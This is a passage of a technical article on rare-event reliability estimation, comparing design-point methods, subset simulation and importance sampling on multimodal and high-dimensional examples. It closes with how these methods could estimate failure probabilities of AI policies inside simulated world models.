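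Karl Breitung, who derived the standard SORM formula, considers this supposed independence from geometry to be the method's basic flaw. As failures get rarer, nearly all of their probability concentrates around the boundary points closest to the origin. In *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, Breitung concludes that any asymptotically correct method must find all of these points, even if it isn't described in terms of them. Finding them all is a hard global optimisation problem, and in his view subset simulation only hides the difficulty. It follows the nearest point of the surface g = c as c falls, but searches only around the points it already has, so it can lose the nearest point when that point jumps.

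Breitung's example uses two functions. With s = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, they are

g₁ = 0.6 + 0.025(u₁ − u₂)² − 0.1s and g₂ = 5 + s,

and the system fails when the smaller one falls below zero. The nearest failure for g₁ is at s = 6, and the nearest for g₂ is at s = −5. (The coordinates printed in the preprint don't match its formulas.) The distances from the origin change with the threshold as follows:

| Threshold c | Distance to g₁ = c | Distance to g₂ = c |
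|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 6 | 5 |

At c = 0.11 the nearest point jumps to the opposite side of the origin. By then the samples have all gathered on the g₁ side, because g₂ is much larger than g₁ near the origin and becomes smaller only beyond about s = −4, which one draw in 32,000 reaches. Breitung's run of subset simulation, with an initial sample of 500, converged to the point at distance 6. The region there has a probability of about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the region the run missed has 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the estimate would be too low by a factor of nearly 800.

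The example is just as hard for FORM. A design-point search that starts at the mean also follows g₁ and reaches s = 6 in one step. Breitung relies on random restarts to find the other point, but nearly all starting points drawn from the input distribution will lie where g₁ is smaller. The starting points have to be spread much more widely. On a circle of radius 10, about half lie where g₂ is smaller.

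Breitung also outlines an alternative that searches for the smallest value of g on a series of nested spheres around the origin. It runs a new global search on each sphere instead of searching only near the previous minimum. This takes more computing and still depends on running enough searches. *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* also describes subset simulation as a disguised form of importance sampling, because both try to find the neighbourhoods of the design points.

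### The reply from the sampling side

Kinnear and DiazDelaO, who develop sampling methods, accept the counterexamples but keep the approach. They argue that moving towards smaller values of g is often a sensible way to find failures, and that it works on a black box that provides no gradients. They also judge a region by how much it adds to the failure probability, not by whether it contains a local optimum. They respond to Breitung by making the sampling explore more carefully, and they test this on two of Breitung's functions.

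The first is piecewise linear, and it fails if x₁ ≥ 4 or x₂ ≥ 5. With g positive for safety, as elsewhere here, it is the smaller of two terms:

- 0.85 − 0.1x₁ up to x₁ = 3.5, and 4 − x₁ beyond it;
- 2.3 − x₂ up to x₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1x₂ beyond it.

The nearest failure point is (4, 0), but the first term is still 0.5 at x₁ = 3.5, while the second has already fallen to 0.3 at x₂ = 2. An algorithm that favours small g therefore tends to move towards the failure region beginning at x₂ = 5, which contains less than 1% of the failure probability.

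The second, called the meatball function, is

g = 30/[(4(x₁ + 2)²/9 + x₂²/25)² + 1] + 20/[((x₁ − 2.5)²/4 + (x₂ − 0.5)²/25)² + 1] − 5.

The limit-state function g has four areas where failures gather. The design point lies near x₁ = −4.3. Along the straight line from the origin to this point, g rises from 8 to almost 26 at x₁ = −2 before it drops to zero. Samples that start near the origin and move towards smaller g therefore move away from the design point.

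Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran sequential importance sampling, a close relative of subset simulation that uses smoothed thresholds, 100 times on the piecewise linear function. The estimates formed two peaks, depending on whether a run had found the design point. Their mean was 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with an exact value of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and their coefficient of variation was 2.8. The mean is uncertain by about 28%, so these runs don't show the systematic underestimate that Breitung alleges. However, an engineer who makes only one run is likely to get an estimate that is far too high or far too low.

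### Making the samples spread out

In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) attribute missed failure regions in one family of sampling methods to the use of a single proposal distribution. At each level, the algorithm moves the proposal's centre to the best sample so far, so it can settle on one region and miss the rest. They instead adapt a set of proposals and weight each draw using the density of the full mixture.

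In *An Efficient Multiple-Point Active Kriging Method for Reliability Assessment*, Gouda, Battisti and colleagues (2026) keep several centres by sorting the samples into clusters and giving each cluster its own component in the mixture. They also replace most model runs with a statistical approximation. On a problem with two failure regions, they estimated a failure probability of 3.52 × 10⁻³ from an average of 27 model runs, about 5% above the Monte Carlo value. They also cite a subset simulation result from 600 runs that is 26% too low, though with so few runs this could be chance. Clustering only sorts existing samples, so it doesn't help with a failure region that has no samples near it.

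Kinnear and DiazDelaO's method, niching importance sampling, searches for regions it hasn't yet visited. It borrows the idea of a niche from evolutionary algorithms, which use niches to find several optima of one function. The search starts from a random point and runs a short Markov chain, usually of ten points. It keeps the point with the smallest g, starts the next chain there, and accepts only points at least as close to failure. When it reaches a failure, it stores that point and starts again elsewhere.

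To avoid returning to the same region, the algorithm treats two points as belonging to different niches if their midpoint is safer than both. At κ = 0.5, for example, the midpoint of the two design points is (2, 0), where g = 1, so they belong to different niches. Later searches reject any point that shares a niche with one already explored. If the algorithm can't find an acceptable starting point, it adds more and more random noise to the candidates, which spreads them well beyond the usual range of the inputs.

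The algorithm then runs longer Markov chains from the stored failures. It fits a mixture to the chains' samples, corrects the share of each component, and uses the mixture as the proposal density. The shares need correcting because the chains seldom cross from one failure region to another, so an unimportant region may contain as many samples as an important one.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO compared the method with sequential importance sampling and with improved cross-entropy, which repeatedly refits a mixture as it moves towards failure. Besides Breitung's two functions, they used a pair of masses on springs and a model of a car's suspension. The table gives the mean of 100 estimates, with the coefficient of variation in brackets:

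| Problem | Monte Carlo reference | Sequential importance sampling | Improved cross-entropy | Niching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear, 2 inputs | 3.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.16 × 10⁻⁵ (2.80) | 2.92 × 10⁻⁵ (0.35) | 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ (0.07) |
| Meatball, 2 inputs | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 × 10⁻⁵ (5.22) | 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ (0.14) | 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ (0.08) |
| Masses on springs, 2 inputs | 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.15 × 10⁻⁵ (2.62) | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ (0.42) | 2.38 × 10⁻⁵ (0.08) |
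| Suspension, 3 inputs | 1.32 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.32 × 10⁻⁶ (0.25) | 1.42 × 10⁻⁶ (0.04) |

Niching needed between 1,400 and 2,600 model runs on these problems, while the other two methods needed at least 10,000. On the suspension model, sequential importance sampling found no failures in 100 attempts. On the piecewise linear function, niching's mean estimate is about 5% below the exact value, which is too large a gap to be chance over 100 runs of the method.

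Improved cross-entropy did well on Breitung's functions with two inputs but not with more. Kinnear and DiazDelaO built a version of the piecewise linear function with 100 inputs by replacing each original input with a scaled sum of fifty new ones, which leaves the failure probability unchanged. Niching still gave 3.06 × 10⁻⁵, but the cross-entropy estimates averaged 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, close to the probability of x₂ ≥ 5 alone. Their coefficient of variation was only 0.24, so comparing the runs would not have revealed that all of them had missed the design point.

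By default, the niching search stores at most about ten failures. If there are more important regions than that, Kinnear and DiazDelaO expect the estimated failure probability to be too low almost every time. They suggest comparing the limit with the algorithm's estimate of the number of important regions, and rerunning the algorithm with a higher limit if the two are close. That number includes only regions the search has found, so the comparison can't reveal a region that every search has missed.

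## What changes with hundreds or thousands of random inputs?

A twenty-second earthquake record with fifty random pushes per second has a thousand random inputs. Gusting wind and soil that varies from place to place lead to similar numbers, and the noise that generative world models use to produce scenes can have many more components. With so many inputs, the design point is still the failure with the highest probability density, but almost no failures happen near it. This is harmless for some failure boundaries, but for others it makes FORM and SORM wrong by many orders of magnitude.

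### Where the samples are

The squared distance of a random point from the origin is a sum of n squared standard normal variables, with mean n and standard deviation √(2n). The distance is therefore close to √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large n is. With 1,000 inputs, 99.9% of samples lie between 29.3 and 33.9 from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but the volume near it is so small that a sample lands within distance 4 with probability about 10⁻⁶⁸⁶. Chiron (2023) calls the thin shell that contains the samples the "important ring".

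Now suppose the boundary is flat and β = 4. In a typical failure, the component along u* is about 4.2, just past the boundary. The other 999 components don't affect whether failure occurs, so they keep their ordinary distribution, which places the point about 31.6 from u*. The density at u* is some 10²¹⁷ times higher than at this typical failure. Measured from the origin, the angle between the failure and u* is 82 degrees, compared with 90 degrees, give or take two, for an ordinary sample. Typical failures therefore resemble the design point only in having a component of about 4 in its direction.

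If the failure boundary is flat, neither FORM's accuracy nor the number of draws needed around u* depends on the number of inputs, n. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* acknowledges that FORM may work well in many engineering problems with many inputs, though it still gives no error estimate.

### How wide the proposal may be

Making the proposal density a little wider than the input distribution is sensible with two or three inputs, because it helps sample failures to the side of the design point, but it ruins the estimate with a thousand inputs.

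Take a flat boundary and one sideways direction w, and let the proposal h have standard deviation σ in that direction instead of 1. The second moment of the estimate gains the factor

∫ φ(w)²/h(w) dw = σ²/√(2σ² − 1),

provided σ² is above ½. Below that, the integral is infinite. The factor is 1 at σ = 1 and larger everywhere else, and the factors for different directions multiply:

| σ | 10 directions | 100 directions | 1,000 directions |
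|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁸² |
| 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.8 | 350 |
| 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 77 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 130 | 2 × 10²¹ |

At β = 3 with 100 inputs, a proposal with σ = 1.2 needs about 67,000 draws for a 10% error, compared with 340 for σ = 1 and 74,000 for plain Monte Carlo. Widening the proposal therefore removes nearly all of importance sampling's advantage over plain Monte Carlo.

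With 1,000 inputs and σ = 1.2, the draws lie about 38 from u*, while the failures lie about 31.6 from it. Both distances vary by less than 1, so the draws practically never land where the failures are. For σ close to 1, the number of draws needed grows by a factor of roughly exp(2n(σ − 1)²), so with 1,000 inputs a 2% error in σ is enough to double it.

*Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (Au and Beck, 2003) reports that design-point proposals remain usable with many inputs if their covariance stays close to the identity matrix, meaning a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlation.

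The proposal must also be centred correctly. Moving it sideways by a distance d multiplies the second moment by exp(d²). The design point has no sideways component, so d = 0. A failure found by random sampling has d ≈ 31.6, which gives a factor of about 10⁴³⁴. It is therefore unusable as a centre, even though it is far more typical of failures than the design point is.

Adaptive methods, which fit the proposal to the failures found so far, have the same difficulty. A full covariance matrix for 1,000 inputs has 500,500 distinct entries, and a few hundred failures are too few to estimate them accurately enough. Chiron therefore favours mixtures with few parameters relative to the number of inputs. Some of these draw the direction and the distance from the origin separately, which keeps the draws inside the important ring.

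### Small curvatures add up

Let β = 3 and suppose the boundary has 1,000 sideways directions, in each of which it bends away from the origin with curvature −0.01:

v = 3 + 0.005 · (w₁² + … + w₁₀₀₀²).

Each curvature is negligible on its own, since the boundary recedes by only 0.005 one unit to the side. But a typical sample has a squared sideways distance of about 1,000, and at that distance the boundary is at v = 8. The true failure probability is 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, while FORM gives 1.35 × 10⁻³.

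| The 1,000 curvatures | FORM | SORM (Breitung) | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All −0.01 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All −0.001 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Half −0.01, half +0.01 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.69 × 10⁻³ | 1.71 × 10⁻³ |
| All +0.01 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 5,600 | 0.97 |

SORM's correction in the first row is in the right direction, but its estimate is still too high by a factor of 190,000. The refinements for moderate β don't fix this. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's version gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and Tvedt's gives a negative number. In the last row, the median inputs are safe and the nearest failure is three standard deviations away, yet 97% of samples fail. Breitung's formula gives 5,600 there, which is impossible for a probability.

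When the individual curvatures are this small, Breitung's formula is reasonable as long as half their sum is well below 1. This half-sum is the average shift of the boundary where the samples lie. It is 5 in the first and last rows, 0.5 in the second and zero in the third, where opposite curvatures cancel. The theorem behind the formula lets β grow while the number of inputs stays fixed, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy here. *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions* (2025) notes that statisticians have extended the Laplace approximation to high dimensions for ordinary distributions, but reports finding no such theory for distributions conditional on a rare event.

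In this example an analyst could still get the right answer from the exact formula for a paraboloid, because the boundary is one. Real boundaries resemble a paraboloid only near u*, and the samples are more than 30 units away. Write s for the squared sideways distance and compare the boundary

v = 3 + 2.5 · (1 − exp(−s/500)).

This boundary has the same design point and the same 1,000 curvatures as the one in the first row, but it levels off at 5.5. Its failure probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, more than forty million times that of the first row. No measurement of slope or curvature at u* would distinguish the two boundaries.

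Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, use geometry to question the significance of the design point, at least for strongly nonlinear problems. In Chiron's summary, design points typically lie outside the important ring, while failures inside the ring account for most of the failure probability. Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010), in *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*, examine how dimension and nonlinearity together limit the approximate methods. Chiron cites them for an example in which the approximation is inaccurate in high dimensions.

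However, a large number of inputs doesn't always mean a large total curvature. The randomly driven systems described earlier have 4,000 inputs because their time steps are small. Halving the step doubles the number of inputs, but the new ones describe faster jitter, which the system smooths out. They therefore add almost no curvature, and SORM can remain accurate.

### What the direction is still good for

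Importance sampling has no bias on the curved boundary, but the design-point proposal is in the wrong place. In the first row of the table, only about one draw in two million fails, so a run of 100,000 draws would most likely return zero. Moving the centre further out along the same line helps enormously:

| Proposal | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| Centred on u*, at distance 3 | 320 million |
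| Centred at distance 7.6 in the same direction | 12,000 |
| The same, with sideways variance 0.93 | 900 |

The proposal has to match the failures, so the identity is the right covariance only when the boundary is nearly flat. In the last row, the failures have a sideways variance of 0.93 because samples closer to the axis meet the boundary sooner. The proposal must therefore have the same variance, even though 0.93 in 1,000 directions is a considerable departure from the identity and seems to contradict Au and Beck's condition.

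Choosing 7.6 and 0.93 requires knowing the shape of the whole boundary. Katafygiotis and Zuev conclude that selecting a suitable fixed proposal is practically impossible for general nonlinear problems with many inputs.

Line sampling uses the direction of the design point u* but not its distance β, so it doesn't matter that the design point is at the wrong distance. Like the SORM-corrected sampling described earlier, it averages Φ(−b) over lines parallel to u*, where b is the distance along each line at which failure begins, but it draws the sideways components from their ordinary distribution. In the first row of the table, about 1,100 random lines give a 10% error, and each line requires a few runs of the model.

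Even five lines make a useful check on FORM. Here all five would meet the boundary at a distance of about 8, give or take 0.2, so an analyst who had computed β = 3 would see that something was wrong. But Chiron warns that for a nonlinear system, the direction of the design point may be a poor guide to the failures in the important ring.

Methods that don't use a design point also need adapting. Subset simulation relies on random walks, and the standard Metropolis algorithm proposes changing all the inputs at once. With 1,000 inputs and steps of standard deviation 1, the proposed point lies about 45 from the origin, compared with about 32 for the current point. The density at the proposed point is lower by a factor of about 10²¹⁷, so the algorithm rejects nearly every step and the walk hardly moves.

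Au and Beck's modified algorithm decides on each component separately, so it accepts about 70% of the single-component moves at the same step size. It then checks whether the resulting point still meets the current threshold on g. Katafygiotis and Zuev explain geometrically why this works. According to Chiron, they also found that if a walk starts from a point with one dominant component, such as (√n, 0, …, 0), a short chain can leave the important ring, and the estimated failure probability then has a large variance. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) found that procedures that perform well with few inputs may become impractical with many inputs, though some types of Monte Carlo simulation can handle them.

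### When every input has to go wrong

In *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023) analyse a failure region shaped like the corner of a box. In their simplest case, the system fails only if all d independent standard normal inputs exceed x. The failure point nearest the origin is the corner (x, …, x), at distance x√d.

A proposal centred on the corner gives each input an even chance of exceeding x, so a draw fails with probability 2⁻ᵈ. The second moment divided by P² is

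[e^(x²) Φ(−2x)/Φ(−x)²]ᵈ,

which is the flat-boundary formula raised to the power d. At x = 1, a 10% error takes about 150 draws with one input, 800,000 with ten and over six billion with twenty. Ten inputs give a failure probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, so plain Monte Carlo would need ten billion runs and the proposal still saves a great deal. FORM, which replaces the corner with a half-space, gives 7.8 × 10⁻⁴.

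The paper also fixes d and lets the failure become rarer. The squared coefficient of variation then grows in proportion to βᵈ, compared with β for a flat boundary. Both count as "asymptotically optimal", the usual standard of efficiency in the field, because any power of β grows more slowly than 1/P. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a poor guide to whether an estimate is practical to compute when d is 50.

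Safety tests of intelligent systems, which can have very many inputs, motivated the work, though the proofs cover only box-shaped regions. The difficulty in this example comes from ten or twenty inputs that all have to be unfavourable at once. Adding a thousand inputs that had no influence on failure would not change the numbers above, so the proofs do not imply that inputs are harmful in themselves.

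### A linear system driven by noise

Consider a system that keeps 90% of its displacement from one step to the next and receives a random push at each step:

x(t + 1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), with x(0) = 0.

The pushes u(0), …, u(19) are independent standard normal variables, and the system fails if x(20) ≥ 10. Writing out the recursion gives

x(20) = u(19) + 0.9u(18) + 0.81u(17) + … + 0.9¹⁹u(0).

Because x(20) is a weighted sum, the boundary is exactly flat. The squares of the weights add up to 5.185, so x(20) has a standard deviation of 2.277. This gives β = 10/2.277 = 4.39 and a failure probability of Φ(−4.39) = 5.6 × 10⁻⁶.

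The design point, u*(t) = 1.93 × 0.9^(19 − t), is proportional to the weights. The pushes grow steadily because an early push has mostly faded by step 20.

| Step t | Push u*(t) | Displacement after the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.36 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 3.11 |
| 14 | 1.14 | 5.74 |
| 19 | 1.93 | 10.00 |

No single push is unusual, since a standard normal variable exceeds 1.93 about once in 37 draws. But twenty pushes combine in this way only about once in 178,000 runs.

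The pushes in an actual failing run are much more irregular than those in the table. Averaged over many failing runs, each push is about 5% larger than in the design point, but it varies between runs with a standard deviation close to 1. The first push is negative in about 40% of failures.

The adjoint method finds this design point in a single backward pass. It starts with a weight of 1 at the final step and multiplies by 0.9 at each earlier step. Scaling the vector of weights to length β gives u*. Importance sampling around u* would then need about 500 draws for a 10% error, compared with 18 million for plain Monte Carlo.

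Lengthening the history from 20 steps to 1,000 lowers β only from 4.39 to 4.36 and barely changes the number of draws. The method works just as well even though the typical failure now lies more than 31 units from the design point.

### Crossing the limit at any time

Engineers usually want to know whether a structure will exceed its limit at any time during a storm or earthquake, not only at the end. They call this the first-passage problem. In the example, the system now fails if x(t) ≥ 10 at any step from 1 to 20. Each step has its own flat boundary and design point, and β falls from 10 at step 1 to 4.65 at step 10 and 4.39 at step 20. The failure region is the union of twenty half-spaces, so its boundary has many kinks.

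Seen from the origin, the design points for steps 19 and 20 are 26 degrees apart, and those for steps 10 and 20 are 71 degrees apart. A proposal centred only on the design point for step 20 would seldom produce a run that peaks at step 10 and then recovers. Au and Beck devised a method that uses all the design points. Xian, Cheung and Su (2025), in *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability*, describe its proposal as a sum of the ideal densities for the separate steps, each weighted in proportion to that step's failure probability.

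In practice, one draw goes as follows:

1. Pick a step t with probability proportional to pₜ = Φ(−βₜ).
2. Draw a number v from the part of the standard normal distribution above βₜ.
3. Draw an ordinary random noise history, and replace its component in the direction of step t's design point with v.
4. Run the system and count the steps M at which it is over the limit.

Every draw fails, because step 3 forces a crossing at step t. A history with M crossings can arise through any of M choices of t, so the proposal density there is φₙ(u)·M/S, where S is the sum of all the pₜ. The weight is therefore S/M, and the estimate is

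P ≈ S × the average of 1/M.

No weight can exceed S, which rules out the very large weights that make other proposals unreliable. Since 1/M is at most 1, the squared coefficient of variation of a single draw is at most S/P − 1. The ratio S/P is the average number of steps a failing run spends over the limit, so the efficiency depends on that number and not on how rare failure is.

In the example, S is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the first-passage probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. A failing run is over the limit for about 1.5 steps, so fifty draws are enough for a 10% error, compared with about three million for plain Monte Carlo.

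The same calculation works for real structures with many moving parts, if they respond linearly. Xian and colleagues write each displacement or stress at each time step as a weighted sum of the random inputs. One simulation of the structure's response to a unit impulse gives all the weights, because a later impulse produces the same response, only delayed. Several independent loads require one simulation each. The distance to each design point is then the permitted limit divided by the length of the vector of weights, so no search is needed.

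Several later methods build on the same structure. Directional importance sampling extends Au and Beck's idea to random directions. The domain decomposition method splits the failure probability into a sum of simpler integrals, and multidomain line sampling evaluates such integrals along lines.

Xian and colleagues study how the first-passage probability changes when a designer alters a stiffness or a damping ratio. They express the change as a sum of integrals over the pieces of flat boundary that enclose the failure region. Their method typically takes between 100 and 1,000 function evaluations, which the designer can reuse for every further parameter. All these methods require a linear system and Gaussian loads. If the structure yields, its response to a second impulse depends on the first, so the formula for the design points no longer holds.

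## What must a world model provide for the method to work?

The noise-driven system of the previous section is a very small world model, a simulator that predicts how a system and its surroundings evolve. Some AI safety researchers want to build far larger ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model.

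A quantitative check then asks how probable it is that the AI system violates the specification if the world behaves like the model. A design-point method would estimate that probability, though an estimate is not a proof. Write sₜ for the state of the simulated world, π for the AI system, aₜ for its action and uₜ for the random inputs at step t. One rollout is

aₜ = π(sₜ), sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ), for t = 0, …, T − 1,

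and the limit-state function g turns the whole sequence of states into one number. The design point is the shortest noise history that makes the AI system violate its specification. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the search for it "most-likely failure analysis", and treat it as a separate task from finding any failure at all and from estimating the failure probability.

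The gradient-based search for failures in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) assumes that a computer can differentiate the simulator and the cost function almost everywhere, and that the random inputs are continuous with known densities. Design-point methods need both of these and several other things.

### Random inputs with a stated distribution

Many simulators call a random number generator while they run. Two runs with the same u then give different values of g, and the failure region has no fixed boundary to search. The programmer can fix this by turning every random draw into an input. A normal draw with mean m and standard deviation s becomes m + su, a uniform draw becomes Φ(u), and an exponential waiting time with mean m becomes −m·ln Φ(−u). If the number of draws varies, as in a street scene with a random number of pedestrians, the programmer can reserve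 inputs for the largest number allowed, since unused inputs do no harm.

Fixing the generator's seed removes part of the randomness. In the linear system of the previous section, x(20) exceeds 10 with probability 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. If an analyst treats only the last ten pushes as inputs and fixes the first ten at zero, β rises from 4.39 to 4.65 and the computed failure probability falls to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, less than a third of the correct value. The first ten pushes supply only 11% of the variance of x(20).

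Design-point methods also need a fully specified distribution. Dawson and Fan's method accepts a density known only up to a constant factor, but that isn't enough for the transformation to standard normal space, which needs cumulative probabilities. Dawson and Fan let the density come from historical data or from constraints on the system's operating conditions. If it comes from constraints, the failure probability doesn't correspond to any observable frequency.

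### A margin instead of a verdict

Importance sampling needs only a pass-or-fail result from each run. The HL-RF search needs more because it divides by the slope, and a pass-or-fail function has zero slope everywhere except at its jump.

Averaging the verdict over random noise makes it smooth but doesn't save runs. Suppose there is one input, u, failure occurs beyond u = 3, and g is 1 for safe and −1 for failed. Averaged over normal noise with standard deviation 1, g has a slope of −0.0089 at the origin. Estimating that slope to within 10% takes about 75,000 runs, even after subtracting g(0) from each result to reduce the variance. Plain Monte Carlo needs about as many to estimate the failure probability.

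The specification should therefore give a graded margin. The standard choice is the robustness of signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Robustness is positive when a rollout satisfies the condition and negative when it violates it. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) gives the full set of rules for computing it. The margin of a basic condition such as "speed above c" is speed − c, and "not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

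Corso and colleagues use the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. With horizontal separation d_h and vertical separation d_v, the margin is

g = min over t of max(d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100).

If the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally and 80 feet vertically at one moment, the inner maximum is 200. If they are later 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet vertically, it is 30, which becomes the margin of the whole encounter. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large magnitudes can dominate the robustness, and that rescaling them requires ranges that may be unknown. This is less of a problem for a design-point search, because dividing the first term by 500 and the second by 100 changes the path of the search but not the design point.

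The minima and maxima create kinks, where the gradient switches abruptly from one term to another. Suppose the system fails only if two inputs both exceed 3, so that g = max(3 − u₁, 3 − u₂). The nearest failure is the corner (3, 3), at distance 4.24. From (3, 0), HL-RF steps to (0, 3), then back to (3, 0), and repeats this cycle indefinitely. Halving the step leads to (1.5, 1.5), where the search gets stuck because an HL-RF step that lowers either term raises the other.

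A minimum in g can cause a worse error with no visible sign. In the first-passage version of the linear system, g is the minimum over t of 10 − x(t). At the origin, all twenty terms equal 10. If the program breaks the tie in favour of the first step, the search stops at a single initial push of 10. This point lies on the boundary, is parallel to the gradient and is closer to the origin than any other failure point nearby, so it passes every convergence test. FORM then gives a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, while the true value is about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

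The usual repair is to smooth the minima and maxima. For m terms a₁, …, aₘ, a smooth minimum is

−(1/k) · ln(exp(−ka₁) + … + exp(−kaₘ)),

which lies below the true minimum by at most ln(m)/k. For the maximum, one can take an average of the terms with weights proportional to exp(kaᵢ), which never exceeds the true maximum. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) recommends approximating both from below, because a positive smooth margin then proves that the rollout satisfies the specification. The smooth failure region therefore contains the real one. In the corner example, the weighted average takes the search from the origin to (3, 3) in one step.

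Smoothing moves the boundary. With twenty time steps and k = 10, the smooth minimum can be 0.3 too low, which is like lowering the permitted displacement from 10 to 9.7. For step 20 alone, that would raise the failure probability from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. A larger k reduces the error but sharpens the kinks. Kapoor and colleagues describe the common practice in deep learning of starting with a small k and raising it during the optimisation. The analyst can do the same in a design-point search, then use the exact margin to compute β and do the sampling. Smoothing doesn't merge the separate design points of an "always" condition, so the analyst still has to start the search from several points or run one search per time step.

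*Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) points out that nested minima and maxima give many inputs a gradient of zero and can make the margin depend on a single moment. It proposes a weighted sum over time, which spreads the gradient across moments. But the sum can stay positive when the condition is violated at one moment, so it defines a different failure. The sum may help guide a search, but it can't be used to calculate the final probability.

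### Gradients through the whole loop

When the AI system reacts to the simulated world, a push affects later states in two ways, directly and through the system's response. The derivative of one step is

dsₜ₊₁/dsₜ = ∂F/∂s + (∂F/∂a)(∂π/∂s).

An analyst who records the AI system's actions and differentiates only the simulator loses the second term. Suppose the linear system keeps 90% of its displacement because a controller removes the other 10% at every step. Without the controller's derivative, all twenty pushes seem equally important, and HL-RF converges smoothly to twenty equal pushes of 1.14. These pushes bring x(20) to exactly 10, so they lie on the failure boundary, but at distance 5.09 instead of 4.39. The resulting probability is about thirty times too low.

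An analyst who can run a neural network inside the same program can compute its derivatives directly. A company's interface usually returns only outputs, in which case the analyst can use finite differences or a fitted approximation of g. Some systems also solve an optimisation problem at every step, for example to plan a route. Dawson and Fan note that a program can often differentiate the solution implicitly, using the equations that the solution satisfies.

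That shortcut can go wrong because simulators also solve equations at each step, and often stop before the solution is accurate. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the derivative of the calculation a simulator ran with the derivative of the equation it was approximating, using a chain of 24 masses joined by springs. With very stiff springs and up to ten solver iterations per step, the two gradients were nearly perpendicular, with cosines that fell to between 0.1 and 0.3.

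In a separate test on a softer chain, they used both gradients to fit the spring stiffnesses to a target motion. With two or more iterations, they could not tell the results apart, provided the same inaccurate solver had generated the target. A fitting procedure can tolerate an inaccurate gradient direction because it only has to keep reducing the error. HL-RF tolerates less inaccuracy because the gradient's direction determines where it stops, as the controller example shows. Shu and colleagues recommend comparing the gradient with finite differences of the simulator at the number of iterations used in practice. Checking a few random directions at the design point takes only two runs per direction.

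A program can keep memory manageable for the backward pass through a long rollout by storing about √T of the T states and recomputing the others. The extra work is a constant number of forward runs, however long the rollout is. A rollout of 10,000 steps requires about 100 stored states.

### Contact and collisions

Even a correctly computed gradient can be useless. In robotics and driving, the main cause is collisions, which are often the failures of interest.

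Let a ball start at height q, fall at speed 1 without gravity, bounce off the floor and rise again. After time T its height is T − q, so starting it a centimetre higher leaves it a centimetre lower at the end. The correct slope is −1. Now simulate this with N steps of length h, reversing the ball's velocity at the end of step k, when it has reached the floor. The final height is

q + (N − 2k)h.

While k stays the same, the slope is +1. Each time k increases by one, the height drops by 2h. So the simulated heights follow the correct line in a sawtooth pattern, but every tooth slopes the wrong way. Smaller steps make the teeth smaller without changing their slope. The sawtooth hardly affects the failure probability, so sampling still works, but a gradient search goes in the wrong direction.

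*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test in which the gradient had the wrong sign at every step size. For idealised bounces, the known fix is to split the time step at the exact moment of impact. Other simulators, such as the widely used MuJoCo, let bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a strong force. In these simulators, smaller steps do correct the gradient but make the simulation very slow. Paulus and colleagues shorten the steps only where the estimated error is too large. In a test with a bouncing cube, this reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same amount of computing.

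If two bodies never touch, the gradient may be exactly zero. In Paulus and colleagues' billiard example, a force acts on a white ball, and the objective is the distance between a black ball and its target. As long as the white ball misses, a small change in the force has no effect on the black one. They fix this by computing the derivatives as if a weak force acted between nearby bodies. The simulation itself runs without this weak force, which would make a walking robot hover above the ground. The resulting vector can lead a search towards contact, but it is not the true gradient of g, which the final steps need. Where the specification allows it, a simpler fix is to choose a margin that is informative before contact, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian instead of the force of the impact.

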